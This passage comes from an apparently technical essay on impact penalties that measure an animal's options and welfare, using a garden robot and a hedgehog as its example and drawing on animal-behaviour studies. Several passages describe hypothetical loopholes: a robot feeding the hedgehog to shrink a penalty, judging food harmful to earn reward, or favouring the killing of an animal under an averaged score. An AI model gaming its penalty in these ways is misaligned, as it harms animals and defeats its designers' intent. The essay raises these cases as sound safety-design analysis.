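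These results support the claim that control over specific things, such as a shock, a noise or a lamp, matters to animals. They don't show that an animal suffers whenever the number of outcomes it can bring about falls. The hedgehog loses 0.53 bits of empowerment when there is a fence on the south side of the lawn, but it may never notice the loss.

### Animals that work for free food

If control feels good, animals should sometimes seek it even when it brings them nothing else. Englund and Cronin describe several such cases. Monkeys preferred choosing the order of their computer tasks to having the computer assign it, even when the assigned order copied their own earlier choices. In another experiment, capuchin monkeys chose between two icons with the same overall rate of reward but different levels of risk. An icon shrank and eventually disappeared if the monkeys didn't pick it. They occasionally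 picked the icon they liked less, apparently to keep it available.

That last result is unusually close to what an impact penalty assumes, since the monkeys temporarily passed up a preferred option to keep another one open. But they may have been guarding against a change in the rewards, or simply reacting to a shrinking icon.

Many animals also work for food when the same food is freely available, which researchers call *contrafreeloading*. Browning and Veit cite a study in which maned wolves spent a lot of time searching for scattered food even though some was available on a tray. They also cite experiments in which primates and rodents pressed a light switch whether the light was initially on or off, as if they wanted to change it more than they wanted light or darkness.

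Browning and Veit acknowledge that the animals might be following fixed instincts and that some contrafreeloading might come from boredom, but they think the better-controlled experiments leave at least some room for a desire for control. Even if the wolves were only bored, a robot that replaced their scattered food with a full tray would take away something they used. Their ability to eat would not fall, so a designer relying on attainable utility would have to list searching for food as a separate goal to count this loss.

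### Is liberty good for animals in itself?

Experiments can show that animals seek control or suffer without it, but they cannot show that options are good for an animal that gains nothing from them and feels no different. Philosophers have debated this as a question about liberty. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that for most animals liberty is only a means to other goods. Schmidt sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

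1. An individual has a moral right to freedom only if it has a sufficient intrinsic interest in freedom.
2. It has such an interest only if freedom by itself makes its life go better.
3. Freedom by itself makes life go better only for autonomous persons.
4. Nonhuman animals are not autonomous persons.
5. Therefore they have no intrinsic interest in freedom, and no moral right to it.

Cochrane defines autonomy as the capacity to frame, revise and pursue one's own conception of a good life, which requires reflecting on one's desires as well as having them. To support the third step, he uses the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero has a pleasant life without knowing that his wife and friends are actors in a television programme. Most people think this life is bad for him. Cochrane thinks this is because Truman cannot make and follow his own plans. A horse has no such plans, so raising it for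 show-jumping doesn't obviously harm it if its owner treats it well, whereas raising a child for gymnastics in the same way would harm the child.

Cochrane is less certain that the fourth step holds for great apes, whales and dolphins, and suggests that, as a precaution, it may be right to treat them as autonomous.

Cochrane also considers two arguments that animals have an intrinsic interest in being free. The philosopher Tom Regan calls an animal autonomous if it has preferences and can act to satisfy them. Cochrane replies that a well-kept dog can do this without being free. Others hold that it is good for animals to live as their species naturally does. Fighting for territory may make a stag a better example of a stag, but if it loses and suffers a painful wound, its life has not gone better for it.

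Cochrane's view is consistent with the stress experiments. If a lack of control makes a dog miserable, then on his view the dog has an interest in control as a means of avoiding misery.

Schmidt grants, for the sake of argument, that freedom has only instrumental value for animals. He rejects the further assumption, which he calls *Elimination*, that we could then provide the other goods directly and forget about freedom. He gives three reasons. An animal's wants change over its life, as a piglet's do when it grows up. People often don't know what an animal wants or needs, and cannot ask it. Animals without control may also become helpless. Schmidt therefore holds that freedom has "non-specific value", meaning value beyond the particular goods one can name in advance.

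Somebody designing an impact penalty is in almost exactly the same position. Nobody can list everything a hedgehog will ever need, so the designer can't have the robot protect only those things. That is a reason to penalise the loss of options whose use is unknown, as empowerment and randomly sampled goals do. Schmidt's argument is also about rules that, like a penalty, apply to many animals over time. He claims only a presumption in favour of freedom, which other considerations can override, and expects extra freedom to be worth less to an animal that already has plenty.

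Giroux rejects the third step of the argument. In *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* (2016), she suggests that being capable of agency is enough for an interest in liberty, which she understands in a negative or republican sense. Negative liberty is freedom from interference, and republican liberty is freedom from domination, meaning anyone's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. On the republican view, a robot that could fence in the hedgehog at any moment has already made it less free. Neither proxy would register this loss as long as the robot builds nothing.

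Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, also holds that agency is enough. He imagines a horse, Florence, whose ranger satisfies all her desires on a schedule, so that she never chooses anything. Wilcox thinks Florence lacks something, even though she would lack nothing if liberty were good only because it helps satisfy desires. She has no part in determining the course of her own life. She also never gets the chance to form more specific desires, such as a wish to swim in a particular lake. A designer who inferred her goals from her behaviour would find only those her schedule had let her develop.

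The intuition about Florence may be unreliable. The example assumes that she feels fine, but the experiments on yoked dogs and marmosets suggest that a real horse in her position might not. A reader who feels sorry for her may be imagining her frustration. If so, the example supports only the claim that control feels good.

Browning and Veit assess welfare by how animals feel, so they count agency as a benefit when it produces good experiences or helps an animal get things it enjoys. In the earlier *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, they stress that freedom comes in degrees and types, and that some types are more valuable than others. Research is then needed to find out whether and how a particular freedom affects welfare.

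A designer can penalize an AI for reducing animals' options without settling whether liberty is good in itself. Not knowing what animals need is enough to justify a general penalty, and the evidence on stress is another reason to protect animals' control. But ignorance is a weaker justification when someone knows that an option is bad for the animal.

### Options that harm the chooser

An *ecological trap* is a habitat that animals prefer even though they survive or breed less well there than in other available habitats. Traps often arise when people change the environment and make a once reliable cue misleading. Mayflies, for instance, recognise water by the polarised light it reflects, and some lay their eggs on dry asphalt, which reflects similarly polarised light.

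Removing such a trap cannot increase an animal's maximal empowerment, because the maximum over a smaller set of behaviours can never exceed the maximum over the full set. The same holds for attainable utility if the model assumes that the animal pursues its goals perfectly. Both calculations assume that the animal could avoid the trap. Removing it can count as a gain only if the behavioural model predicts that the animal will choose badly.

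Suppose a hedgehog sleeps each day in either its old nest or a heap of branches that the gardener has stacked for a bonfire. A camera records it in the heap on 80 of 100 days. The gardener is going to light the heap one day soon, and a hedgehog asleep inside would have a 50% chance of dying. The robot can fence off either place while the hedgehog is out, and the hedgehog then has to use the other.

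| Measure | Loss if the robot fences off the heap | Loss if the robot fences off the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over where it sleeps | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over whether it survives | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Effective empowerment over where it sleeps | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Attainable utility, both places weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attainable utility, weights inferred from the camera | 0.8 | 0.2 |
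| Capability to survive, if it always chose the safer place | 0 | 0.5 |
| Capability to survive, if it chooses as recorded | none (a gain of 0.4) | 0.1 |

The second row shows that looking far enough ahead to include the fire doesn't help. The hedgehog always survives if it sleeps in the nest and dies half the time if it sleeps in the heap, so its choice affects whether it lives. The channel from its choice to its survival is mathematically the same as the one for the loose garden gate. Fencing off the heap removes this influence, so the robot incurs a penalty for taking away an option that might kill the hedgehog. Sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which an animal can return, would avoid this penalty because it leaves out death.

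Inferred goals give the worst result. At λ = 6, the robot loses 4.8 points for fencing off the heap and 1.2 for fencing off the nest. If a finished fence earns 3 points wherever it stands, the robot shuts the hedgehog out of its safe nest and leaves the heap open. The inference is correct that the hedgehog prefers the heap, but that preference leads the robot to protect the wrong option.

The rescue counts as harmless only in the last two rows, and both depend on a goal the designer supplied, survival. With the recorded behaviour, the hedgehog's chance of surviving is 0.6 while both places are open (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½), and it rises to 1 once the heap is closed. A loss-only penalty doesn't count this gain, but an absolute-value penalty would discourage the rescue. The last row also gives the nest little protection, because the hedgehog seldom sleeps there while the heap is open.

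Exaggerated stimuli cause similar mistakes. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on an oversized model egg instead of their own. Taking the model away would help the bird hatch its chick, but if its goals were inferred from its behaviour, this would count as a larger loss than taking the real egg. Similarly, a green lamp attracted male glow-worms in a study by Moubarak and colleagues. If a garden had a lamp like this, a designer could easily infer that the males want it, even though switching it off would leave them more time to find a mate.

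Overeating is different because food is good for the animal up to a point. Cochrane and Wilcox both mention dogs that would eat themselves into ill health, and Rault, Hintze and colleagues (2020), in *Positive Welfare and the Like*, make the same point about a lifetime of treats. Suppose a dog can take from zero to seven portions a day from a feeder and always takes seven, until a robot limits it to three. If the dog can tell the amounts apart, its empowerment falls from log₂ 8 to log₂ 4, a loss of 1 bit. With one goal for each amount, average capability falls from 1 to 0.5. With goals inferred from behaviour, all the weight is on seven portions, so the loss is 1, the largest possible. Sustainable empowerment doesn't help, since a dog can recover from any single meal.

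If the goal is to run without pain a year from now, the limit improves the dog's capability, provided the model predicts the overeating and its effects. Browning and Veit similarly recommend that human carers guide and constrain an animal's choices when its welfare is at risk, and otherwise offer choice wherever they can.

A designer could exempt the removal of harmful options from the penalty, but this would be easy to abuse. If a fence across the feeding bed earns 3 points, a robot that decides which options are harmful would have an incentive to conclude that the food is bad for hedgehogs. Someone other than the robot should therefore decide. There is often also a way to avoid removing any options, such as building the bonfire on the day the gardener means to light it.

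## Harms that leave an animal's options intact

The garden robot's loud tool causes the hedgehog pain, but the hedgehog can still reach 13 cells in two moves. Its empowerment is 3.70 bits with or without the noise. The penalty is λ times the change in empowerment, which is zero, so raising λ doesn't help the hedgehog.

The tool is one instance of a general argument:

1. An options penalty responds only to losses in the options it measures.
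2. Some harms to animals cause no such loss.
3. Therefore an options penalty ignores those harms.

The first premise follows from the formula for the penalty. The second is a claim about animals, and it would be false if everything that hurt or frightened an animal also took away something it could do. For example, noise can mask sounds that an animal needs to hear, and a good enough sensory model would include that loss. The argument concerns any harm that remains after the model accounts for such effects.

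### Racing hearts and calm behaviour

In a study published in 2015, the biologist Mark Ditmer and colleagues flew a small drone over four wild black bears in Minnesota that had GPS collars and heart monitors. The bears were two mothers with cubs, a one-year-old male and a female that had just entered her hibernation den, according to Science News' *A UFO would stress out a bear*. The researchers made 18 five-minute flights about 20 metres above the bears. *The heart rates of black bears spike when drones fly overhead* (Akpan, 2015) reports that heart rates rose sharply on every flight and often doubled. One mother's rose from 41 to 162 beats per minute.

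Only two of the 18 flights dramatically changed how a bear moved, so a robot monitoring the bears through their GPS collars would have had little sign that anything was wrong during the other 16. After one of the two, a bear walked nearly 7 km in 28 hours and entered a neighbour's territory. A robot that counted the places she visited might have recorded this as an increase in her freedom.

Jerod Merkle, a zoologist who was not involved in the study, told Akpan that a racing heart shows a bear preparing to fight or flee. That reaction doesn't prove harm, and Ditmer's team concluded that the bears weren't very stressed overall. Their heart rates usually returned to normal within about ten minutes, according to Akpan, or half an hour, according to Science News, although one bear took three and a half hours. The study shows that an animal can react strongly when nothing blocks its way, but it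 is weaker evidence of lasting damage because it covered only four bears and short drone flights.

Bears can also get used to drones. In *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus*, Ditmer, Werden and colleagues (2019) made 80 flights over five captive bears. Each bear's heart rate rose by at least 41 beats per minute on at least one flight, but by the third week the average rise was below 10, and the bears still tolerated the drone after a 118-day break. These bears already lived around people and lawnmowers, so wild bears may take longer to habituate. Habituation may also be dangerous, since bears seem to use road noise as a warning when they cross roads.

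Even people who know an animal well can misjudge its stress. In *Inside out*, Moraes, Laske and colleagues (2021) implanted heart monitors in six captive maned wolves and recorded 19 occasions when staff held a wolf in a narrow crate. Staff rated each wolf as calm or stressed. For wolves raised by their parents, the estimated heart rate was 164 beats per minute when they seemed calm and 171 when they seemed stressed, compared with an average of 89 for all six wolves before anyone arrived. For hand-reared wolves, it was around 150 whether they seemed calm or stressed. This shows that calm behaviour is poor evidence that an animal is calm, but it doesn't directly support the second premise, because a crate does take away options.

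The same study includes a case much like the loud tool. One wolf's heart reached 296 beats per minute, which Moraes and colleagues attribute to a lawnmower in the enclosure and noise from a nearby construction site. This was a single recording, not an experiment.

Studies that record only behaviour cannot rule out physiological reactions. *Assessing the disturbance potential of small unoccupied aircraft systems* found no visible reaction among grey seals to small fixed-wing drones, but acknowledges that the seals may have had physiological reactions the study did not capture.

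### Which harms fall outside the measure

Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, describe three theories of what is ultimately good or bad for an animal. On a hedonist theory, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. On a desire theory, an animal's good depends on whether it gets what it wants. An objective list theory adds other goods, such as health, play, social interaction and control over one's environment. An animal's options correspond most closely to control over its environment.

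Coghlan and Parker imagine an AI system that closely confines animals but gives them many pleasures and little pain. A hedonist might approve, while an objective list theorist might object that the animals have too few activities, choices and relationships. An options penalty would also penalize the confinement. The loud tool is the opposite case, because the animal suffers but keeps its choices, so the penalty is zero even though the hedonist objects.

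Animals can also feel fear without losing any options. Coghlan and Parker mention a trial of delivery drones in Canberra that ended after nesting ravens attacked the drones. The ravens could still fly everywhere they had before, but they apparently saw the drones as a threat to their young or territory.

Early illness is harder to classify. Coghlan and Parker warn that an automated system could give an animal the wrong amount of food or medicine, and that nobody might notice until it was sick. *Biologging and biotelemetry tools bridge behaviour and physiology* (Cooke, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) describes two species that reacted very differently to infection. Kudu antelope with pneumonia cut their activity by 60%, which would lower their capability if the behavioural model included the drop. Monkeys with a fever kept socialising, although other monkeys attacked and injured them more often.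 A measure based on the monkeys' own behaviour could easily miss the fever.

Losing a companion can even raise an animal's measured empowerment. Suppose a goat is on a grid like the hedgehog's, with a companion lying two cells to the north. The companion occupies one of the 13 cells the goat could otherwise reach in two moves, leaving 12. If a robot takes the companion away, the goat's empowerment rises from 3.58 to 3.70 bits. If the goat can also groom its companion, it has one more outcome while the companion is there. The count is then 13 both before and after the removal, so the measured loss is still zero.

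Coghlan and Parker mention distress and grief in surviving group members as a harm of AI systems that find and kill feral animals. But separation isn't always harmful. In the maned wolf study, staff moved one male away from his family after fights broke out, and his average heart rate fell from 108 to 95 beats per minute. He also had a new enclosure and a female next door, so it isn't certain which change lowered it. A penalty for every separation would have discouraged the move.

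Some harms fall outside the penalty because of its baseline. Coghlan and Parker count foregone benefits as harms, such as a failure to develop AI that could improve veterinary care. If a hedgehog is already ill and the robot does nothing, the outcome is the same as the inaction baseline, so the penalty is zero. In a later paper, *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI* (2024), Coghlan and Parker write that harming an individual makes it worse off than it is or would otherwise be. An impact penalty can use either comparison, with the initial state or with inaction, but neither requires the robot to help.

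### Looking further ahead

A defender of options penalties could dispute the second premise by arguing that lasting pain eventually reduces an animal's abilities, so a penalty calculated over a long enough horizon should reflect it. Heitzig and Potham treat harm to humans similarly. If their robot could give somebody the means to hurt themselves, it would weigh the power those means provide now against the power the person might lose later.

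Penalizing an animal's future loss of options works for injuries and for diseases that end in disability or death, but it does not count the suffering itself. Suppose an infection hurts a hedgehog for 30 days and then halves the number of places it can reach, a loss of 1 bit. With a discount of 0.9 per day, that loss counts as only 0.04 bits on the first day. The figure would be the same if the hedgehog had felt no pain, because the penalty is for the disability.

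Once an animal has fully recovered from a harm, a measure of its options no longer registers that harm. A bear whose heart rate returns to normal within half an hour has all its options the next day. Measuring its options over a longer horizon would not capture any terror it felt during those 30 minutes.

The designer would also need to know how stress reduces an animal's abilities over months or years. According to *Effects of severe anthropogenic disturbance on the heart rate and body temperature*, nestlings in noisy areas had shorter telomeres, the caps that protect the ends of chromosomes. That suggests lasting damage, but nobody can calculate from it how many places an adult bird will be unable to reach. Ditmer and colleagues describe the chronic effects of continual disturbance as unknown.

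### Adding pain to what the animal senses

Empowerment depends on what an animal can sense, so a designer could count the animal's internal state as part of what it senses. This idea has been part of empowerment from early on. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, list keeping a good internal sugar level among the drives that empowerment was meant to unify.

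Empowerment reflects an animal's loss of control over its body if the measure includes internal states. A healthy hedgehog at the feeding bed can end up full or hungry, depending on whether it eats, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If an illness stops food from relieving its hunger, this falls to 0.

An empowerment penalty does not penalize the harm a loud tool does to a hedgehog. The hedgehog can still reach 13 outcomes, but all of them are now painful instead of pain-free. Its empowerment stays the same because empowerment doesn't depend on how good or bad the outcomes are.

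The tool's noise can even increase the hedgehog's empowerment. If the hedgehog can curl up to block out the noise, it could also use its second move to curl up in any of the five cells it can reach with its first. These five pain-free outcomes bring the total to 18, so the tool raises the hedgehog's empowerment by 0.47 bits. In silence, curling up would add no outcomes because it would not change the hedgehog's position or pain.

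This reply therefore needs a model of what the animal feels and how its actions affect those feelings, but doesn't use the fact that pain is bad. Salge and Polani propose that robots protect people by maintaining people's empowerment, but they don't regard this as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

### Making freedom from pain a goal

Attainable utility can count pain as a harm if the designer makes being free of pain one of the auxiliary goals. The loud tool then lowers the hedgehog's capability for that goal from 1 to 0.

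However, the size of the penalty depends on the weight given to the goal of being free of pain. With 13 goals for the cells and one for being free of pain, all weighted equally, the tool lowers average capability by 1/14 and a fence lowers it by 4/14. A λ of 10.5 just cancels the 3 points the robot earns for a fence. At that λ, the penalty for the tool is 0.75 points, so the robot would run the tool to earn a single point. Heitzig and Potham's individual power cannot give the pain goal more weight, because one of their conditions is that only the spread of capabilities counts, whichever goals they belong to. To give it more weight, the designer has to drop that condition and decide how many cells of lawn an hour without pain is worth.

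A hedgehog that feels fine now also has a capability of 1, even if it has just eaten something that will cause it pain in an hour. The goal therefore has to cover a period of time, such as staying free of pain until morning.

The measures also miss some harms when an animal has to choose between its goals. Suppose the robot runs the tool beside the feeding bed, and the noise hurts the animal only there.

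| Goal | Capability without the tool | Capability with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1 | 1 |
| Be free of pain | 1 | 1 |
| Eat while free of pain | 1 | 0 |

A hedgehog that has to put up with pain to eat can still eat, or it can avoid the pain by going hungry. A penalty that checks these two goals separately finds no loss, so the designer has to include eating without pain as a goal of its own.

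For each goal, someone must work out which situations hurt the species and whether the animal could escape them. A goal about pain also doesn't cover fear or the loss of a companion, which is a reason to start with an established list of welfare needs.

### A separate welfare term

The designer could instead accept that options are not enough and add a second penalty:

task reward − λ · max(0, O(baseline) − O(outcome)) − μ · max(0, W(baseline) − W(outcome))

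W is a score for the animal's welfare, and μ is the number of points the robot loses for each unit of welfare the animal loses. The formula counts lost welfare and lost options separately, so the robot can't make up for causing pain by opening a gate.

For known disturbances, W can be simple. The designer could lower it for every decibel of noise near the hedgehog, just as *CineWild* penalises a filming drone for entering an animal's field of view. This takes some knowledge of hedgehogs' hearing but no measurements of the hedgehog itself. It accounts for the loud tool but misses any cause of distress that the designer didn't think of.

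Detecting unexpected distress requires evidence from the animal, and the available signs are ambiguous. In maned wolves, heart rate rose with activity (correlation 0.69), so a penalty on heart rate would discourage a robot from letting a wolf run about. Fear may also slow the heart. When staff drove three wolves a short distance by truck, the wolves' heart rates first rose to 154–176 beats per minute, then fell to 105–146 while the animals stayed frozen in place. Moraes and colleagues suggest this may have been a fear response.

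Ditmer told Mongabay (2019) that stress hormone levels would be hard to link to particular drone flights, because animals have many other sources of stress and the hormones reflect a longer period than a flight. In birds, chronic noise can also lower the baseline level of a stress hormone while raising the response to a sudden shock, so a low reading could come from a relaxed bird or from one that has lived beside a motorway for months.

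Collecting the data can itself harm the animals. Ditmer and colleagues acknowledge that implanting the monitors disturbed the bears, and they retrieved the recordings only a year later, when the bears were under anaesthetic. The maned wolves' monitors could transmit wirelessly, but only every two hours and only near a receiver. A robot has to estimate the effect on welfare before it acts, so it would need a model trained on such recordings that also applies to animals without implants.

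Coghlan and Parker add that the accuracy of automated welfare monitoring is largely unproven. They also warn that such monitoring could come to define welfare, and that its measurements may be skewed towards health or performance. Under the formula above, a robot would then have no reason to avoid harms that the monitor doesn't detect, unless those harms also reduced the animal's options.

### Painless death

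Suppose the robot kills the hedgehog in its sleep. This is almost the reverse of the loud tool, because the hedgehog loses every option without feeling pain or fear. If W measures only how much an animal is suffering, the death doesn't change the welfare term. Empowerment still falls from 3.70 bits to 0.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a death harms the animal. Coghlan and Parker explain that some deny it, perhaps because they think animals have no desires about the future that death could frustrate. Others reply that some animals do have such desires, or that death deprives an animal of good things it would otherwise have had. Hedonists can accept the second reply, because those good things include future pleasures.

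An options penalty resembles the view that death harms an animal by depriving it of what it would otherwise have had, since both compare the death with what would otherwise have been possible. But the penalty counts only possibilities within its horizon, not good experiences. With a horizon of two moves, the penalty is 3.70 bits for killing a young hedgehog and the same for killing one that would have died the next day.

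A slow poison might incur no penalty. If the hedgehog dies a day after the robot poisons it, the poison doesn't affect its options over the next two moves. By the time it dies, a stepwise inaction baseline already includes its death, so there is no loss to penalise. To penalise the killing, the designer needs either a horizon longer than the poison takes to work or a baseline in which the robot has done nothing since the start.

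A penalty can also miss a death, depending on how the designer combines the animals' scores. Suppose one hedgehog on open lawn has 3.70 bits of empowerment and another beside a fence has 3.17, an average of 3.44. If the robot kills the second hedgehog, the average over living animals rises to 3.70. A loss-only penalty is then zero, and an objective that rewarded higher averages would favour killing whichever animal had the fewest options.

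The remedy is to keep every animal from the baseline in the calculation and give the dead ones 0 bits, which lowers the average to 1.85. Heitzig and Potham's formula for a population similarly covers a fixed set of people. A person with unlimited power adds nothing to its total, so leaving out the dead would amount to treating them as all-powerful.

If the calculation still includes animals after they die, it also penalizes putting down an animal that is dying in pain. Coghlan and Parker accept that death is sometimes good for a suffering animal. But both terms of the penalty count only losses, so a robot assisting a vet would incur a penalty for the options the animal still had and get no credit for ending its pain. The designer would have to exempt deaths that the vet has ordered.

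## Using lists of welfare needs to choose the goals that count

If goals are sampled at random, reaching a patch of lawn counts as much as reaching a feeding bed. If they are inferred from the animal's behaviour, they leave out anything its surroundings lacked. A designer can partly avoid both problems by starting from welfare scientists' lists of animals' needs. These lists also cover pain, noise and fear, which can harm an animal without reducing its options.

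### The Five Domains Model

Scientists designed the Five Domains Model in 1994 to grade how badly research, teaching and testing affect animals. New Zealand has required such grading since 1997, and people now use the model for farm, zoo, companion and wild animals too. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) describes the current version. The last column of this table is an illustration, since the model contains no goals for hedgehogs.

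| Domain | What it covers | Possible goals for the hedgehog |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nutrition | Food and water, including their quality and variety | Eat and drink enough before morning |
| 2. Physical Environment | Conditions the animal can't escape, such as heat, noise and light | Stay out of painful noise all night |
| 3. Health | Injury, disease and fitness | Stay uninjured |
| 4. Behavioural Interactions | Dealings with the environment, other animals and humans | Forage, explore, keep away from badgers |
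| 5. Mental State | What the animal feels as a result of the other four | None of its own |

Assessors infer the animal's feelings from evidence in the first four domains, so separate goals for the fifth would count the same harm twice. Mellor and colleagues likewise advise assigning each source of an experience to only one domain.

Until 2020 the fourth domain was called "Behaviour", and people used it to record whatever the animal was doing. But behaviour is evidence about every domain. An animal that seeks shade may be too hot, which belongs under Physical Environment. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the model's developers had already thought of the fourth domain as "The Agency Domain" for several years, and the new name was meant to make that clear. The domain concerns what an animal chooses to do, rather than responses strongly driven by hunger or pain.

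That makes it the domain closest to empowerment and attainable utility. However, Mellor and colleagues give credit for an opportunity only if there is evidence that the animal uses it, whereas an options penalty does not require such evidence.

The model also provides no numbers. Assessors grade harms from A to E and benefits from 0 to +++, and Mellor and colleagues reject numerical grades because they suggest more precision than anybody can achieve. A robot has to compare a harm with 3 points for a fence, so its designer must add numbers to the model.

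Welfare Quality, a framework best known for its farm animal protocols, produces an overall rating that covers feeding, housing, health and appropriate behaviour. *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol* explains that assessors combine many indicators into 12 criteria, then four principles and finally one category.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum bases her list of capabilities on what justice requires for animals, rather than on how to assess their welfare. It includes life, bodily health, emotions, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. By "capabilities" she means opportunities that animals are entitled to, whereas in an impact penalty the word refers to probabilities. In her view, having plenty of one capability cannot make up for lacking another.

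### Behaviours that animals need to perform

Giving an animal what it is trying to get does not always satisfy it. Mellor and colleagues mention stabled horses that still want to graze for hours even though their concentrated feed meets all their nutritional requirements. Researchers use the term *behavioural needs* for behaviours that an animal is motivated to perform even when somebody else supplies the end result.

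*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025), an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, mentions hens that go through the motions of dust-bathing on bare wire. It counts a behaviour as a need if the animal's welfare suffers when it can't perform it. A *want* is a preference whose frustration doesn't necessarily cause measurable harm. Littlewood and colleagues worry that this distinction makes good experiences look like a luxury. An impact penalty can include both needs and wants, and give wants a smaller weight.

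Behavioural needs therefore require goals of their own. If the robot walls the hedgehog into its nest and brings it a bowl of food every evening, the hedgehog's capability to have eaten stays at 1, but its capability to spend part of the night foraging falls to 0. A model with a foraging goal has to record what the hedgehog has done, as well as where it is and whether it is full.

### From a list to a penalty

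A designer could turn a list of needs into auxiliary goals in five steps, which adapt methods written for humans and simulated agents.

1. Choose the needs for this species and list each one once. If "eat", "find food" and "catch beetles" all appear, food gets three shares of the weight.
2. Express each need as a set of states to reach or to stay in. Having eaten by morning is a state to reach, and the hedgehog's capability is the probability that it gets there in time. Being out of painful noise is a condition to maintain.
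3. Give each need a weight wᵢ, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Let the weights depend on the season and the animal's condition.
5. Reserve a share ε of the total weight for goals that nobody thought to list, and spread it over randomly sampled goals.

The capability to stay in a set of states for k steps is

- M₀(s) = 1 if s is in the set
- Mₖ(s) = E[Mₖ₋₁(s′)] if s is in the set and k is at least 1
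- Mₖ(s) = 0 if s is not in the set

Here s′ is the next state. If the hedgehog starts away from the noise and has a 90% chance of avoiding it each hour, its capability to avoid the noise for eight hours is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

The penalty is then λ times

(1 − ε) · Σ wᵢ · max(0, Cᵢ(baseline) − Cᵢ(outcome)) + ε · R

where Cᵢ is the hedgehog's capability for need i, whether to reach or to maintain, and R is its average loss over the random goals.

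The fourth step is needed because the importance of a need can change. A hibernating hedgehog needs an undisturbed nest far more than a feeding bed. *Evaluation of the Feasibility, Reliability, and Repeatability of Welfare Indicators* notes that seasonal hunger in grazing animals may not be a welfare problem if they can cope with it. The animal's body can also help set the weights. According to *Mental Experiences in Wild Animals*, low body condition is a scientifically validated indicator of hunger in horses, so a designer could give food more weight for a thin horse.

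Weights that change can create a loophole, however. Suppose food has a weight of ½ when the hedgehog is hungry and 0.1 when it is full, and λ is 10. The penalty for building the northern fence is then 5 points before a meal and 1 point after. A robot that earns 3 points for the fence could feed the hedgehog before building to get the smaller penalty. The hedgehog will be hungry again the next evening, so the weights should reflect its needs over the whole time the fence will stand.

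### The hedgehog's nest, water and food

Suppose the list contains only the hedgehog's nest, water and food, each with a weight of 1/3. Without a fence, the hedgehog can reach all three in two moves, so its average capability is 1. The northern fence cuts off the food and lowers the average to 2/3. The southern fence cuts off none of the three, so the average stays at 1.

If a finished fence earns 3 points, any λ above 9 stops the robot from building the northern fence, but no λ stops it from building the southern one.

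Now reserve a quarter of the weight for the 13 random cells, which leaves a quarter each for nest, water and food. Each fence puts four cells out of reach. The losses are

- northern fence: ¼ + ¼ · 4/13 = 0.33
- southern fence: ¼ · 4/13 = 0.08

The robot now builds neither fence if λ is above 39, and only the southern one if λ is between about 9.2 and 39. At λ = 10 the penalty for the southern fence is 0.77 points. The random cells therefore stop the robot from fencing off the grass for a trivial reward, but a more valuable task can still justify the fence. This seems about right for land that the hedgehog might need for a reason nobody has thought of.

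The table adds a version in which staying out of painful noise is a fourth need.

| Goals | Northern fence | Southern fence | Loud tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 random cells | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Nest, water and food | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Nest, water and food, with a quarter of the weight on random cells | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Nest, water, food and no painful noise | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the last row penalises the loud tool, but with equal weights a night of noise counts exactly as much as losing the feeding bed.

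### What mink will pay for a swim

One way to find better weights is to make animals work for what they want. In a *consumer-demand test*, the experimenter makes a resource harder to reach, for instance by making a door heavier, and records how much of it the animal still uses. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains the reasoning, which comes from economics. People buy fewer luxuries when prices rise but keep buying necessities, so a resource that an animal keeps using when it takes almost any amount of effort to reach is probably a need.

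The best-known example is *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001). A manuscript of the study, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes 16 adult mink, each living in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. One compartment had a pool of water 20 cm deep, and the others contained a nest box of hay, a raised platform, novel objects, toys, a plastic tunnel or nothing. The mink had to push through weighted doors to enter, and the researchers varied the weights from week to week.

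The pool came first on all four measures of value, including the most weight the mink would push to reach it and how little they cut their visits as the weight increased. Science News reported that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total for the pool than for the hay, which came second.

The researchers then blocked access to some of the resources for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by 50% when the mink had no food and by 34% when they had no pool, but did not rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. The manuscript describes the difference between the two rises as not significant, though the reported test statistic (t = 2.47) would normally count as significant with 14 animals. The pool may therefore matter somewhat less than food.

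Nielsen and colleagues give average maximum prices for four resources. These prices come from doors of up to 3 kg, but the manuscript describes doors of up to 1.25 kg, so the prices may belong to a different stage of the work. The last column divides each price by the total to give a weight.

| Resource | Highest price paid (g) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 2,062 | 0.31 |
| Pool | 2,000 | 0.30 |
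| Tunnel | 1,312 | 0.20 |
| Toys | 1,281 | 0.19 |

These weights would make losing all its food only about 1.6 times as bad for a mink as losing a plastic tunnel, which can't be right. There is a limit to how hard a mink can push, even when it is starving, so demand tests are better at ranking needs than at measuring how much more one matters than another. If the designer used the rises in cortisol instead, food would get a weight of 0.60, the pool 0.40 and the hay nest zero, although the mink worked hard for the hay.

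### Do mink need to swim?

Researchers have argued for two decades about what the mink results mean. One problem is that mink make fewer but longer visits when a door gets heavier, so a drop in visits may not mean that they value the resource less. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* therefore recommends using the "maximum price", the most effort an animal will make to reach a resource, because it depends less on how the animal arranges its time.

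Hansen and Jensen, whose experiments Nielsen and colleagues review, instead made mink press a lever for two minutes of access at a time. The mink worked as hard for a running wheel as for water, and harder for either than for an empty box. When one required more presses, the mink did not use the other more, so the wheel apparently did not substitute for the water. The experiment supports the claim that mink value water, but not that water is uniquely important to them.

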